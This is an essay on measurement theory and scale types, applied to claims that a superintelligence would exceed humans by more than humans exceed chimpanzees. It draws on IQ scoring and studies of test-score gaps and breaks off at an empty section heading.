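# Scale types and the comparison of intelligence gaps

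## The claim about intelligence gaps and the four types of scale

Writers on artificial intelligence use "superintelligence" to mean a machine intellect that exceeds the human one in virtually every domain. They often say that the gap between such a machine and humans would be larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. This claim compares two distances, which requires a scale with more structure than a ranking needs. Measurement theory, a field shared by psychologists, philosophers and mathematicians, studies which claims different types of scale can support.

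The best-known picture of the comparison comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes two versions of a line that he draws in lectures. The first runs from "Village Idiot" on the left to Einstein on the right and covers the intelligences that people meet in daily life. The second has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two side by side, and continues right towards imaginary minds such as a brain the size of Jupiter. Yudkowsky puts the two men together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them, while a chimpanzee's brain design is much further from either man's.

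Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram in 2006 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Yudkowsky, Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture. He had grown up on science fiction full of planet-sized minds, and he supposed that Hofstadter still thought of Einstein as the far end of the line.

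In comments on the essay at the blog Overcoming Bias, a reader named Shane accepted the order of the points but asked what the scale was. Einstein might be 20 percent smarter than Shane, three times smarter or ten times smarter, and each answer would be correct on some scale of intelligence. Another reader noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the anatomical argument would also place mice close to Einstein. Anna Salamon distinguished two scales that the diagram combines. One measures how much design effort it takes to build a mind. On that scale, the distance between chimps and humans is immense compared with any distance between humans, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. The other measures what a mind can accomplish. She thought the comparison was less obvious on that scale, especially if one compares technological achievements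 by subtraction rather than by their logarithms.

Yudkowsky conceded that these were different scales but doubted that they would diverge as much as the commenters expected. He replied that anyone can stretch the distance between Einstein and the village idiot at will by choosing a scale such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He wanted to know whether a scale that looks natural from some nonhuman viewpoint would also stretch it. He also objected to counting accomplishments, because if one of two identical Einsteins were in an asylum and the other were free to do physics, the second would score far higher. He meant to picture whatever in a mind generates accomplishments. This is a reasonable requirement for a scale, but it does not specify which scale to use.

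### The gap claim and its variants

Let C, H and S stand for chimpanzees, humans and a superintelligent system, and, wherever they appear in a formula, for the numbers that some scale assigns to the three. The gap claim is then

S − H > H − C.

Hofstadter disagrees with Yudkowsky about how widely intelligence varies among humans. The wider that spread, the more the gap claim depends on which human H stands for.

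The claim circulates in several forms. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky's line implies that an AI that takes ten years to get from mouse to chimp and ten more to reach an average person might pass Einstein a day later. Alexander recalled that he had once found the argument really convincing. In support of it he lists several "objective terms", including the amount of evolutionary work, the number of neurons and performance on various tasks, and in any of these the mouse–chimp gap is supposed to dwarf the human one. In the web essay *Plenty of Room Above Us*, the distance from Einstein to the village idiot is instead tiny beside the distance from the village idiot to a mouse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent AI might be smart in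 the way that an average human is smart compared with a beetle or a worm.

Those "objective terms" need not agree with one another. *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of one chapter of Bostrom's book, includes an extract from a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a similar point. Bostrom holds that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity brought humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis answered that a much larger increase, in the animals that came before humans, had brought no such gain. If he is right, the larger difference in brains corresponds to the smaller difference in power.

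Other authors express the gap as a multiple. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average human. This comparison divides S by H. Thorstad objects to the hypothesis's assumptions about growth, which are a separate problem from the division.

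In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines an AI as superintelligent, or AI++, if it exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. With M for the mouse and H for the most intelligent human, the condition is S − H ≥ H − M. Any scale worth considering puts mice below chimpanzees, so H − M is larger than H − C, and a system that meets Chalmers's standard also satisfies the gap claim.

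Chalmers assumed, as a simplification, an intelligence measure that gives every system a value, and he let δ be the difference between the first AI to surpass humans and its creator. In his argument, each AI then builds a successor that is smarter by at least δ, and enough steps lead to superintelligence. He granted that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He also considered making δ a ratio and requiring that superintelligence be a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

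For example, suppose that a measure gives humans the value 1 and that each generation of machines doubles the previous value, giving 2, 4, 8 and so on. The seventh generation, at 128, is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a human on this measure. Now replace every value x with x/(1 + x). The order of the systems stays the same, but humans now have the value 0.5 and no machine ever reaches 1, so nothing can be twice as intelligent as a human. To avoid this, Chalmers admits only measures that fit our intuitive ones well enough for "far greater than human" to keep its ordinary sense. The claim then depends on intuition, and Yudkowsky and Hofstadter had opposite intuitions when they looked at the same line.

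The difficulty returns in Chalmers's more formal version of the argument, which avoids the word intelligence and refers instead to a parameter, a function from cognitive systems to positive real numbers. By his definition, a parameter measures a capacity if it gives the higher number to whichever system has more of that capacity. This condition concerns only order, although he remarks in parentheses that one might also want the degrees to correspond. The next step uses ratios, since it requires a rise in the parameter to bring at least a proportionate rise in the ability to build systems that score high on it. In the doubling example, the original values meet this requirement and the values x/(1 + x) do not, yet both measure the same capacity under this definition.

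### Stevens's four types

The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who directed the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory at Harvard. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured, and after years of debate its 19 members were no closer to agreement. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations means. The committee's test case was the sone, a scale of loudness that Stevens had helped create, so he had a stake in the outcome.

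Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement in the broadest sense is the assignment of numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on how much the numbers can be changed and still represent what was measured. Centimetres and inches represent length equally well, as the statistician David Hand explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996). Stevens wanted researchers to use only statistics that remain valid when one legitimate set of numbers is exchanged for another. Such changes are now called admissible transformations.

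| Scale type | Example | Relation that the numbers record | Admissible transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Same or different | Any one-to-one substitution |
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness of minerals | Greater or less | Any strictly increasing function |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 |
| Ratio | Length | Equal ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 |

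Stevens expected complaints about the first row, since numbers used as labels hardly seem to measure anything. If two players swap numbers, the team loses no information as long as it updates its list.

On the Mohs scale, talc is 1, diamond is 10, and a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number. A geologist could move diamond to 1,000, leave the other numbers unchanged, and still predict every scratch correctly. The gap between corundum, at 9, and diamond would grow from 1 to 991 without any change in the minerals.

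Temperature allows much less freedom. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and both are rises of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero of each scale is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the first is no longer twice the second. Length has a natural zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

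Stevens offered a quick check for scale type. If adding a constant to all the values loses nothing, the scale is not a ratio scale, and if squaring or cubing them loses nothing, it is not even an interval scale. Measurement theorists later developed this idea into a test of whether a statement about numbers is meaningful, which requires that its truth not change under any admissible transformation. Among the forms of the gap claim, "S is above H" relies on order, S − H > H − C relies on differences, and Thorstad's "orders of magnitude" relies on a zero.

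Stevens listed scales of intelligence among his examples of ordinal scales, along with hardness and the quality of leather. He wrote that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales", and he saw no need to say what zero intelligence would be. He admitted that averaging such scores strictly breaks his rules, but he would not forbid it because it often leads to fruitful results.

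### How an IQ score is made

IQ is the obvious candidate for a numerical scale of intelligence. It began as a quotient in the early twentieth century, when testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so that a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This method doesn't work for adults, because their test scores stop rising with age. David Wechsler, an American psychologist whose first test came out in 1939, popularised the scoring that test publishers use today.

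Under this later method, the publisher gives the test to a norm group, a sample that stands in for the population. A new test-taker earns a raw score, which is a count of points on the items, and the scorer finds the place of that raw score among those of people of about the same age. The last step turns the place into a number:

IQ = 100 + 15 × z(p).

Here p is the share of the norm group with a lower score, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal curve has that share of its area to the left. Someone in the middle has p = 0.5 and an IQ of 100. Someone who scores higher than 84 percent of the group gets 115, and someone who scores higher than about 97.7 percent gets 130.

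This formula uses only the order of the raw scores. If the publisher squared every raw score, each person would keep the same place and so the same IQ. The spacing comes from the normal curve, which the publisher supplies, so the result is bell-shaped whatever the raw scores looked like. Percentiles record the order equally well but space people differently. The steps from 100 to 130 and from 130 to 160 are equal in IQ points, but the first covers about 48 percentile points and the second a little over 2. Psychologists disagree about whether anything in the mind corresponds to the equal IQ steps, and more basically about whether mental abilities are quantities at all. Stevens seems to have been unsure. His 1959 classification, which appears in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and "standard scores", the family that includes modern IQ, as interval with a question mark.

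The formula also produces scores too rare to expect in anyone alive. In a population of 8 billion, the highest scorer would be expected to have a z of about 6.33, or an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 200 corresponds to one person in roughly 76 billion, more than nine times the number alive. Real tests have this problem at much lower scores. The Differential Ability Scales, an American battery for children, has a norm sample of 3,480 and reports scores as high as 170. The top scorer in a group of that size would be expected to score about 152, while 170 corresponds to one child in about 650,000. The publisher compares children with others of their own age, so the actual comparison groups are even smaller. Scores at the top of the range therefore come from extending the curve beyond the highest-scoring child in the sample.

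IQ in its ordinary form cannot support the gap claim, because it gives a number to H but not to S or the chimpanzee. A system S that outscored every human would have p = 1, and no finite point on the normal curve has all of the area to its left. A chimpanzee that scored below every human would have p = 0, and no finite point has zero area to its left.

Writers sometimes extend the IQ scale by assigning scores themselves. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) has an "augmented" IQ on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200, with a warning in capital letters that IQ does not work like this. The numbers are only meant to illustrate how an AI might climb from one level to the next. Taken at face value, though, they support Hofstadter's view. The village idiot is 30 points above the chimp and 140 below Einstein. With average humans as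 H, Einstein would qualify as S, since he is 100 points above them and they are only 70 above chimps.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an IQ score is informative only so far as we know what goes along with it, an objection that would hold even if somebody found a defensible way to extend the scale. We know that people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and do well in demanding jobs. But if we learned that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, Bostrom says, we would have no idea what it could do. On the modern formula, that score is about 424 standard deviations above the mean, a rarity of one person in a number with nearly 39,000 digits. We would not even know that the machine had the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve the puzzles in intelligence tests and little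 else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's term for machines of roughly that kind, "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere.

At this point Bostrom gave up on using a single number for intelligence. He listed six strategically important tasks, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research, and asked whether each imaginary system had the skills to excel at them.

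## When a comparison of two gaps means something

Bostrom's list of tasks doesn't assign any mind a single number, so it gives no gaps to compare. Anyone who keeps the gap claim needs numbers for C, H and S, and a way to tell whether the result of the comparison depends on the minds or on an arbitrary choice of numbers. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) sets out the test for this that later measurement theorists adopted.

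### The invariance criterion

Suppes and Zinnes split the theory of any measuring procedure into two problems. The first is to show that observable relations among things, such as "less heavy than" among weights, have the same structure as some familiar relation among numbers. The second is to find which changes to the numbers preserve this match. These changes are the admissible transformations, and they determine the scale type. Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it.

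Their example is the weather. "Today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" fails the test, as "twice as hot" does, because it is true of 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit but false of the same temperatures in Celsius. "One rise in temperature was 0.95 times the next" passes because it is true in Celsius whenever it is true in Fahrenheit.

Adding "in Fahrenheit" to the statement about 1.10 would make it plainly true, but it would then describe the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. Suppes and Zinnes remark that if the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would favour Fahrenheit over Celsius, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. The same question of arbitrariness arises when someone places a chimpanzee, a human and a machine on a line. The gap claim may well be true of the line, but it is unclear what observation of minds would favour that line over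 another with the same order and different spacing.

Meaningful statements can be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the mathematician Fred Roberts, who gives the example that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo. That claim is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit of weight, so it is meaningful. A critic who calls the gap claim meaningless in this technical sense is not calling it false or incomprehensible.

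Suppes had stated the idea in 1959 in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, which lists intelligence and the hardness of minerals among the properties that people measure only ordinally. Louis Narens, a mathematical psychologist, later added meaningfulness to set theory as a basic notion alongside membership, as Suppes explains in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Meaningfulness*. Suppes and Zinnes conceded in a footnote that invariance might be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness.

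Falmagne and Narens (1983) point out in *Scales and Meaningfulness* that it matters whether the quantities in a law share one transformation. In Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electric charges, a change of unit affects both charges alike. The gap claim also needs C, H and S to share one transformation. If C came from a test for primates, H from an IQ test and S from a set of problems designed for machines, anyone could rescale each number separately, and even "S is above H" could change from true to false.

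### What follows from order alone

Suppose the only established fact is that C < H < S. The scores 0, 1 and 3 represent this order correctly and make the upper gap 2 and the lower gap 1. The scores 0, 2 and 3 represent it just as well but make the upper gap 1 and the lower gap 2. An ordinal scale permits both sets of scores, so the gap claim is not meaningful on that scale.

The example generalises to any scores C < H < S and any positive number r. The function that moves C to 0, H to 1 and S to 1 + r, with straight lines joining the three points, rises all the way, so it is admissible. It makes the upper gap exactly r times the lower one, so the same order is compatible with an upper gap a million times as large as the lower gap or a millionth as large. The same holds with more minds. If ten stand in order, each of the nine gaps between neighbours can take any positive value, whatever the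 other eight are.

Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a simple recipe for turning a ranking into numbers, which shows how a scorer can introduce spacing without noticing. The first item gets any positive number r. An item that ranks above it gets r + 1/2, and an item that ranks below it gets r/2. If we start with humans, chimpanzees get r/2 and a superintelligence gets r + 1/2, so the lower gap is r/2 and the upper gap is 1/2. If r = 4, the three scores are 2, 4 and 4.5, and the lower gap is four times the upper. If r = 1/2, they are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and the upper gap is twice the lower. The claim that the upper gap is larger is true whenever r is less than 1, so its truth depends on the scorer's arbitrary choice of r.

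Even an ordinary smooth function can reverse which gap is larger. If the scores are 1, 3 and 4, the lower gap is 2 and the upper gap is 1. Cubing the scores gives 1, 27 and 64, so the lower gap becomes 26 and the upper gap becomes 37.

Order alone establishes that a gap is at least as large as any gap it contains. If C < H < S, for example, then S is further from C than H is on every ordinal scale, because any increasing transformation keeps S above H. The earlier step from Chalmers's definition to the gap claim used this fact, since the gap from mouse to human contains the gap from chimpanzee to human. When neither gap contains the other, order doesn't determine which is larger. Two gaps that lie side by side can take any sizes, as the proof above showed. Two overlapping gaps share their middle part, so the comparison depends on the parts left over, which lie apart and can also take any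 sizes.

A writer who knows only the order can correctly say that a superintelligence would stand further above chimpanzees than humans do, but this is much weaker than the gap claim. Yudkowsky's comparison of the gap from chimp to village idiot with the gap from village idiot to Einstein also involves adjacent gaps, which is why Hofstadter could accept the order of the points and reject the picture.

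### Differences, ratios and "10,000 times smarter"

An interval scale is enough for the gap claim. Its admissible transformations are x′ = ax + b with a > 0, and they turn the two gaps into

S′ − H′ = a(S − H) and H′ − C′ = a(H − C).

The constant b cancels, and a multiplies both gaps, so the larger gap stays larger. The ratio of the gaps also stays the same, so a statement such as "the upper gap is ten times the lower" is meaningful too.

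The claim S − H > H − C can also be written without subtraction as S + C > 2H, which puts humans below the midpoint between chimpanzees and the superintelligence. Suppes and Zinnes show that it is not meaningful to say that the sum of two temperatures exceeds a third, because shifting the zero by b adds 2b to one side and b to the other. Here the shift adds 2b to both sides, so the comparison is unaffected. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that nobody can say in general whether a scale permits addition, because the answer depends on the whole statement.

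People dispute whether chess ratings, or the ability scores that test theorists derive from statistical models, have equal intervals. Even being able to judge directly which of two gaps is larger would not immediately give someone an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes consider three things with scores 1, 1.5 and 3, where the only known facts are the order and that the second gap is larger. If the first two scores are fixed, the third can be any number above 2. An observer of three minds might therefore establish that the gap claim is true without knowing how much larger one gap is. With 20 or more things and no extreme gaps among them, the comparisons would determine the scores fairly closely.

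A ratio scale makes ratios meaningful as well as differences, so "gap" can mean either, and the two meanings can give opposite answers. Let C = 1, H = 10 and S = 30 on some scale with a natural zero. By subtraction, the lower gap is 9 and the upper gap is 20, so the gap claim is true. By division, humans score 10 times as high as chimpanzees and the machine scores only 3 times as high as humans, so the gap claim is false. Changing the unit changes neither result. Salamon had this choice between differences and ratios in mind when she contrasted subtracting achievements with comparing their logarithms.

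For positive scores, the ratio version is always stricter than the difference version. The difference version requires S > 2H − C and the ratio version requires S > H²/C. The second threshold is higher by (H − C)²/C, which is positive. With C = 1 and H = 10, a machine must score above 19 to satisfy the difference version and above 100 to satisfy the ratio version. If it scores between 19 and 100, two people who agree on every measurement can disagree about whether the gap claim is true.

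Cubing the scores in the earlier example does not change which ratio is larger. For scores of 1, 3 and 4, the ratio of the second to the first is 3 and the ratio of the third to the second is about 1.33. After cubing, these ratios are 27 and about 2.37. Raising scores to a positive power can change which of two differences is larger, but not which of two ratios is larger. Some scales permit such powers, and on them the gap claim is meaningful if it compares ratios but not if it compares differences.

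Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, has predicted an artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than humans. This is a claim about S/H, so it needs a ratio scale. Suppose humans score 1 on a test and the machine scores 10,000. If the test's zero is only a convention, its makers could add 100 to every score. Humans would then score 101 and the machine 10,100, making the machine 100 times as smart. On an IQ scale, 10,000 times the average score of 100 is 1,000,000. But a tester could instead report how many standard deviations each person is above the mean. The average person would then score 0, and a machine with 10,000 times that score would also score 0, so it would be of average intelligence.

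If Son's figure referred to a scale with a natural zero, it would imply the difference version of the gap claim, because the machine would exceed humans by 9,999 times the human value, while humans could exceed chimpanzees by at most the human value itself. The ratio version would still require that humans be less than 10,000 times as smart as chimpanzees. The significance of either result would depend on what the scale measures, since machines already exceed humans by huge factors on many quantities with a natural zero, such as the speed of long division.

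### Reading scores in American schools

So far C, H and S have stood for single scores, but humans are a group, which writers usually represent by its average. Suppose that three people score 1, 4 and 9 and a machine scores 5. The human average is about 4.7, so the machine is above it. If a tester squares all the scores, which preserves their order, the human average becomes about 32.7 and the machine's score becomes 25. The machine is now below the human average, although it still outscores the same two people. The median human, who scores 4 before squaring and 16 after, is below the machine either way. The problem doesn't arise for a machine that outscores everybody, but it matters for all comparisons of overlapping groups.

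The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed how much this can matter in real data. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had reported that Black children in the United States started school only modestly behind white children in reading but fell much further behind by third grade, at about age nine. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (2012), Bond and Lang asked whether this growth in the gap depended on the spacing of the test scores. They define the gap in each grade as the difference between the white and Black average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade.

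In an example from their paper, a perfect test measures three skills that children must learn in a fixed order, so a child can have one of four scores, a, b, c or d. Numbering the scores 0 to 3 treats the steps between them as equal, but few people would call them equal if the first skill is reading and writing English, the second is reading and writing Latin, and the third is fluent conversation in Latin. Suppose two Black children score a and c, two white children score b and c, and a year later every child has moved up exactly one step. For the same answers, the change in the gap between the groups depends on how the scores are spaced. With the scores 0 to 3, the gap has not changed. If b and c are very close together, it has fallen from about 1.15 standard deviations to nothing. If a is very close to b and c to d, it has grown from nothing to about 1.15.

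The real data came from the Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (CNLSY), with about 2,800 reading comprehension scores per grade, and the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), with 11,414 children who started kindergarten in 1998. Bond and Lang transformed the scores with sixth-degree polynomials, discarding any that reversed the order of two scores. They looked for the transformations that made the gap grow least and most between kindergarten and third grade, and for those that made early scores correlate best with later ones.

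| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLSY, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| CNLSY, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| CNLSY, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
| CNLSY, best correlation | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| ECLS-K, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
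| ECLS-K, best correlation | 0.47 | 0.73 | +0.26 |

In the CNLSY, the same test answers are compatible with a gap that more than doubles or one that nearly vanishes, depending on the scale. The growth in the ECLS-K is less sensitive to the choice of scale, though one scale reduces it to almost nothing. Part of the published growth comes from how the scales space the scores. Bond and Lang calculated that if every child in the ECLS-K had kept the same rank from kindergarten entry to third grade, the original scales would still have shown the gap growing by 0.09.

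Bond and Lang argue that the extreme scales should not be ruled out just because they look odd, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps. They say the shapes are no stranger than the distribution of income or wealth in the United States. They also note that abilities may come in jumps, such as the step from recognising words to understanding a text. The CNLSY test was built around such a step, since children had to pass a word-recognition test before they could take the comprehension test.

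Groups can be compared on an ordinal scale. Bond and Lang credit the statistician Bruce Spencer with the observation that one group strictly outranks another only if a larger share of it scores above the cut-off, wherever the cut-off is set. This comparison ranks the groups without measuring the distance between them, so it cannot show whether the distance grew.

They found the same habits in research on happiness, where investigators average answers on scales of a few points. Two researchers had even written that people who earned $55,000 were just 9 percent more satisfied than people who earned $25,000. Like Son's 10,000, the 9 percent is valid only if the scale has a true zero. If the two groups had averaged 5.45 and 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 10, numbering the same answers from 1 to 11 would cut the difference to 7.5 percent.

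### Tying scores to later outcomes

Bond and Lang's own remedy was to convert test scores into years of schooling, which already have a unit. In a follow-up paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), they replaced each score with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. If children who scored 11 went on to complete 10.6 years on average and children who scored 12 completed 10.8, then the step from 11 to 12 is worth 0.2 years. They had 3,853 children in the CNLSY whose schooling they could follow past the age of 22.

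On a test of word recognition, the gap at first appeared to grow, from 0.20 years of expected schooling in kindergarten to 0.60 in third grade. But tests of young children are noisy, and noise compresses this kind of scale. Some children score high through lucky guesses, which lowers the average schooling of everyone with that score, while unlucky children raise the averages at the bottom. Bond and Lang used each child's earlier test scores to estimate the compression, then scaled the gap up to correct for it. The corrected gap in word recognition was 0.64 years in kindergarten and 0.68 in seventh grade. When they combined three tests, the gap averaged about 0.9 years and changed little from kindergarten to seventh grade. A few measures of family background accounted for most or all of it. The journal version, Bond and Lang's *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*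 (2018), describes the result as an interval scale.

A scale of expected schooling is an interval scale, but a constant gap on it doesn't show that later schooling makes no difference. If a low score in kindergarten predicts that a child will attend worse schools, the kindergarten gap already includes the effect of those schools. The gap might also widen or narrow by some other standard. The choice of outcome matters too, because scores tied to wages are spaced differently from scores tied to the logarithm of wages. An earlier paper by the same researchers calls the choice between the two essentially a judgment about welfare.

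Salamon's suggestion that a scale might record what a mind can accomplish amounts to using the same method to space out chimpanzees, humans and a superintelligence. This first requires an outcome that all three have in common. Chimpanzees do not finish school or earn wages, and the outcomes that do apply to every species can get the order wrong. Population, for example, puts ants far above people.

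The method also needs many individuals with the same score but different outcomes, because it averages over those outcomes. Each species has only one history, and that history reflects much besides the ability of individual minds, since people lived without cities or writing for most of human existence. Yudkowsky's example of Einstein in the asylum illustrates the same point with a single life. Bond and Lang can accept that children's outcomes depend on more than ability, because they set out to measure expected schooling, with all its causes. That doesn't work for someone who wants to measure the mind apart from its circumstances.

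A superintelligence has no record of outcomes. Its place on the scale would depend on extending the link between scores and outcomes beyond every observed case, the weakness Bostrom saw in an IQ of 6,455. Even with outcomes for all three, say 1, 10 and 30 in some unit of accomplishment, the truth of the gap claim would again depend on whether we compared the outcomes or their logarithms. The method looks more promising for people and machines that do the same paid work, where many workers and systems produce results with a price. That would put H and some machines on one scale but leave chimpanzees off it.

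### Football numbers

Many statisticians reject the idea that scale types should restrict what researchers do with numbers. Their favourite text is a two-page story published in 1953 by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) retells it. A professor breaks Stevens's rules by averaging his students' grades and feels so guilty that he retires early. His university gives him a vending machine and a hundred quadrillion cloth numbers to sell to its football teams. The second-year team buys its numbers first. The first-year team then complains that its own numbers are unusually low and that the older players are laughing.

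The professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician averages the first-year numbers, compares the result with the average for the whole stock, and finds that an average that low would be very unlikely by chance. The professor objects that football numbers are only labels and that nobody should average them. The statistician replies that the numbers "don't know where they came from" and challenges him to draw fresh samples from the machine. The professor does so many times and gets an average that low only twice. He concludes that someone tampered with the machine, gives the team new numbers and comes out of retirement.

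An average that Stevens's rules seem to forbid has produced a sound conclusion. Zand Scholten and Borsboom, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, reply that the conclusion is about the machine, and that the numbers are mere labels only for the players. The average indicates how strongly the machine favours low numbers. They argue that this bias has a structure that yields an interval scale, so Stevens's rules allow the statistician's calculation. They add that the calculation would miss some kinds of tampering. If the older players had removed the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99, they would have tampered with the machine just as much, but its average would hardly have changed.

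The criterion of Suppes and Zinnes gives the same result. "This machine issued lower numbers than a fair one would" is about the printed numbers themselves, which nobody proposes to change. But "The second-year players are better, because their numbers average higher" uses the numbers to draw a conclusion about the players, and that reasoning would no longer hold if the teams exchanged shirts.

Software companies had begun to sell statistics programs that asked users for the scale type of their data and then refused some calculations. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) argues that strict use of the types forces researchers to throw away information by converting good data into ranks. Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson, who both ran companies that made statistics software, cite simulations in which it made no difference to typical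 analyses whether a scale was ordinal or interval. They quote the statistician John Tukey, who asked what knowledge does not ultimately rest on approximation. They think experience should decide which statistics are appropriate, and say that forbidden statistics have often led to useful findings.

Another of their objections concerns the four types themselves. A percentage fits none of Stevens's types, because its ends are fixed at 0 and 100 and no shift or change of unit is admissible. Test results for AI systems usually come as percentages. Suppose three systems answer 50, 75 and 99 percent of the questions correctly. Since nobody may transform the numbers, the criterion allows any comparison of them, but different comparisons give different answers about which gap is larger. In correct answers, the lower gap is larger, at 25 points against 24. By the ratio of error rates, the upper gap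 is larger, because the lower step cuts the error rate by half, from 50 percent to 25, and the upper step cuts it to a twenty-fifth, from 25 percent to 1. These are all facts about that set of questions. A test with more hard questions would give different percentages for the same systems, so a claim about their ability needs a further argument.

*Measured Inference*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, calls the writers who enforce Stevens's rules "bureaucrats". Researchers can accept the criterion of meaningfulness without enforcing those rules, because it limits what a statement can claim about the things measured, not which statistics they may compute. Bond and Lang discovered which conclusions depended on the scale by calculating averages and standard deviations for dozens of arbitrary scales. Suppes and Zinnes thought the quarrel over permissible statistics called for a clearer account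 of what each measurement had established. They suggested, among other things, asking how closely a set of scores approximates an interval scale.

The best defence of the gap claim against the proof about order is that the steps on intelligence scales are approximately equal, an idea Stevens also invoked. This defence is weaker for gaps than for most uses of test scores. The psychologist Robert Thorndike, whom Bond and Lang quote, wrote in 1966 that assuming equal steps usually does little harm in rough studies of how two variables are related, but that the assumption is "a good deal more critical" for something as fragile as a change in a score. Comparing two gaps is at least as fragile, because it sets one difference against another.

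A claim that one gap is larger than another can hold even if the spacing of the scale is known only approximately. Suppose that the upper gap is k times the lower gap on some preferred scale, and that no other reasonable scale stretches one part of that scale more than m times as much as another part. Changing scales can then shrink the ratio of the upper gap to the lower by a factor of at most m, so the upper gap is larger on all these scales as long as k is greater than m. Someone who thinks the upper gap is a hundred times the lower can therefore be quite unsure about the spacing. This kind of knowledge goes beyond order but falls short of equal intervals, and some philosophers support taking it seriously. *On Measurement Scales*, a 2021 paper by Cristian Larroulet Philippi, argues that the standard division into scale types can make researchers too cautious and calls for a subtler framework.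 But anyone defending the gap claim has to justify the limit m with evidence about minds. If only the order is known, m can be arbitrarily large and no value of k is enough.

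## Whether minds can be put in a single order

The arguments so far have assumed that C < H < S, but putting minds in a single order requires the comparison "at least as intelligent as" to have two properties, which Hedden and Nebel (2024) define in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*. The comparison is complete if, for any two minds, at least one is at least as intelligent as the other. It is transitive if, whenever X is at least as intelligent as Y and Y is at least as intelligent as Z, X is also at least as intelligent as Z. The ordering of numbers has both properties, so numerical scores cannot represent a comparison that lacks either one. For a finite collection of minds, the two properties are also enough to ensure that scores can represent the ranking.

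People can be put in a single order by height because height is one quantity. If intelligence consists of many abilities, whether minds can be ordered this way depends on how one combines those abilities. Under what Hedden and Nebel call the Strong Pareto Rule, mind X is at least as intelligent as mind Y only if X does at least as well on every ability. This rule is transitive but not complete, because it does not rank two minds when each is better than the other at something. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order.

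A majority rule, which ranks one mind above another if it does better on most abilities, ranks more pairs but can produce a cycle. Suppose the order of three AI systems from best to worst is A, B, C at programming; B, C, A at translation; and C, A, B at chess. A beats B at programming and chess, B beats C at programming and translation, and C beats A at translation and chess, so no scores can represent this ranking.

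### Ayumu and the numerals

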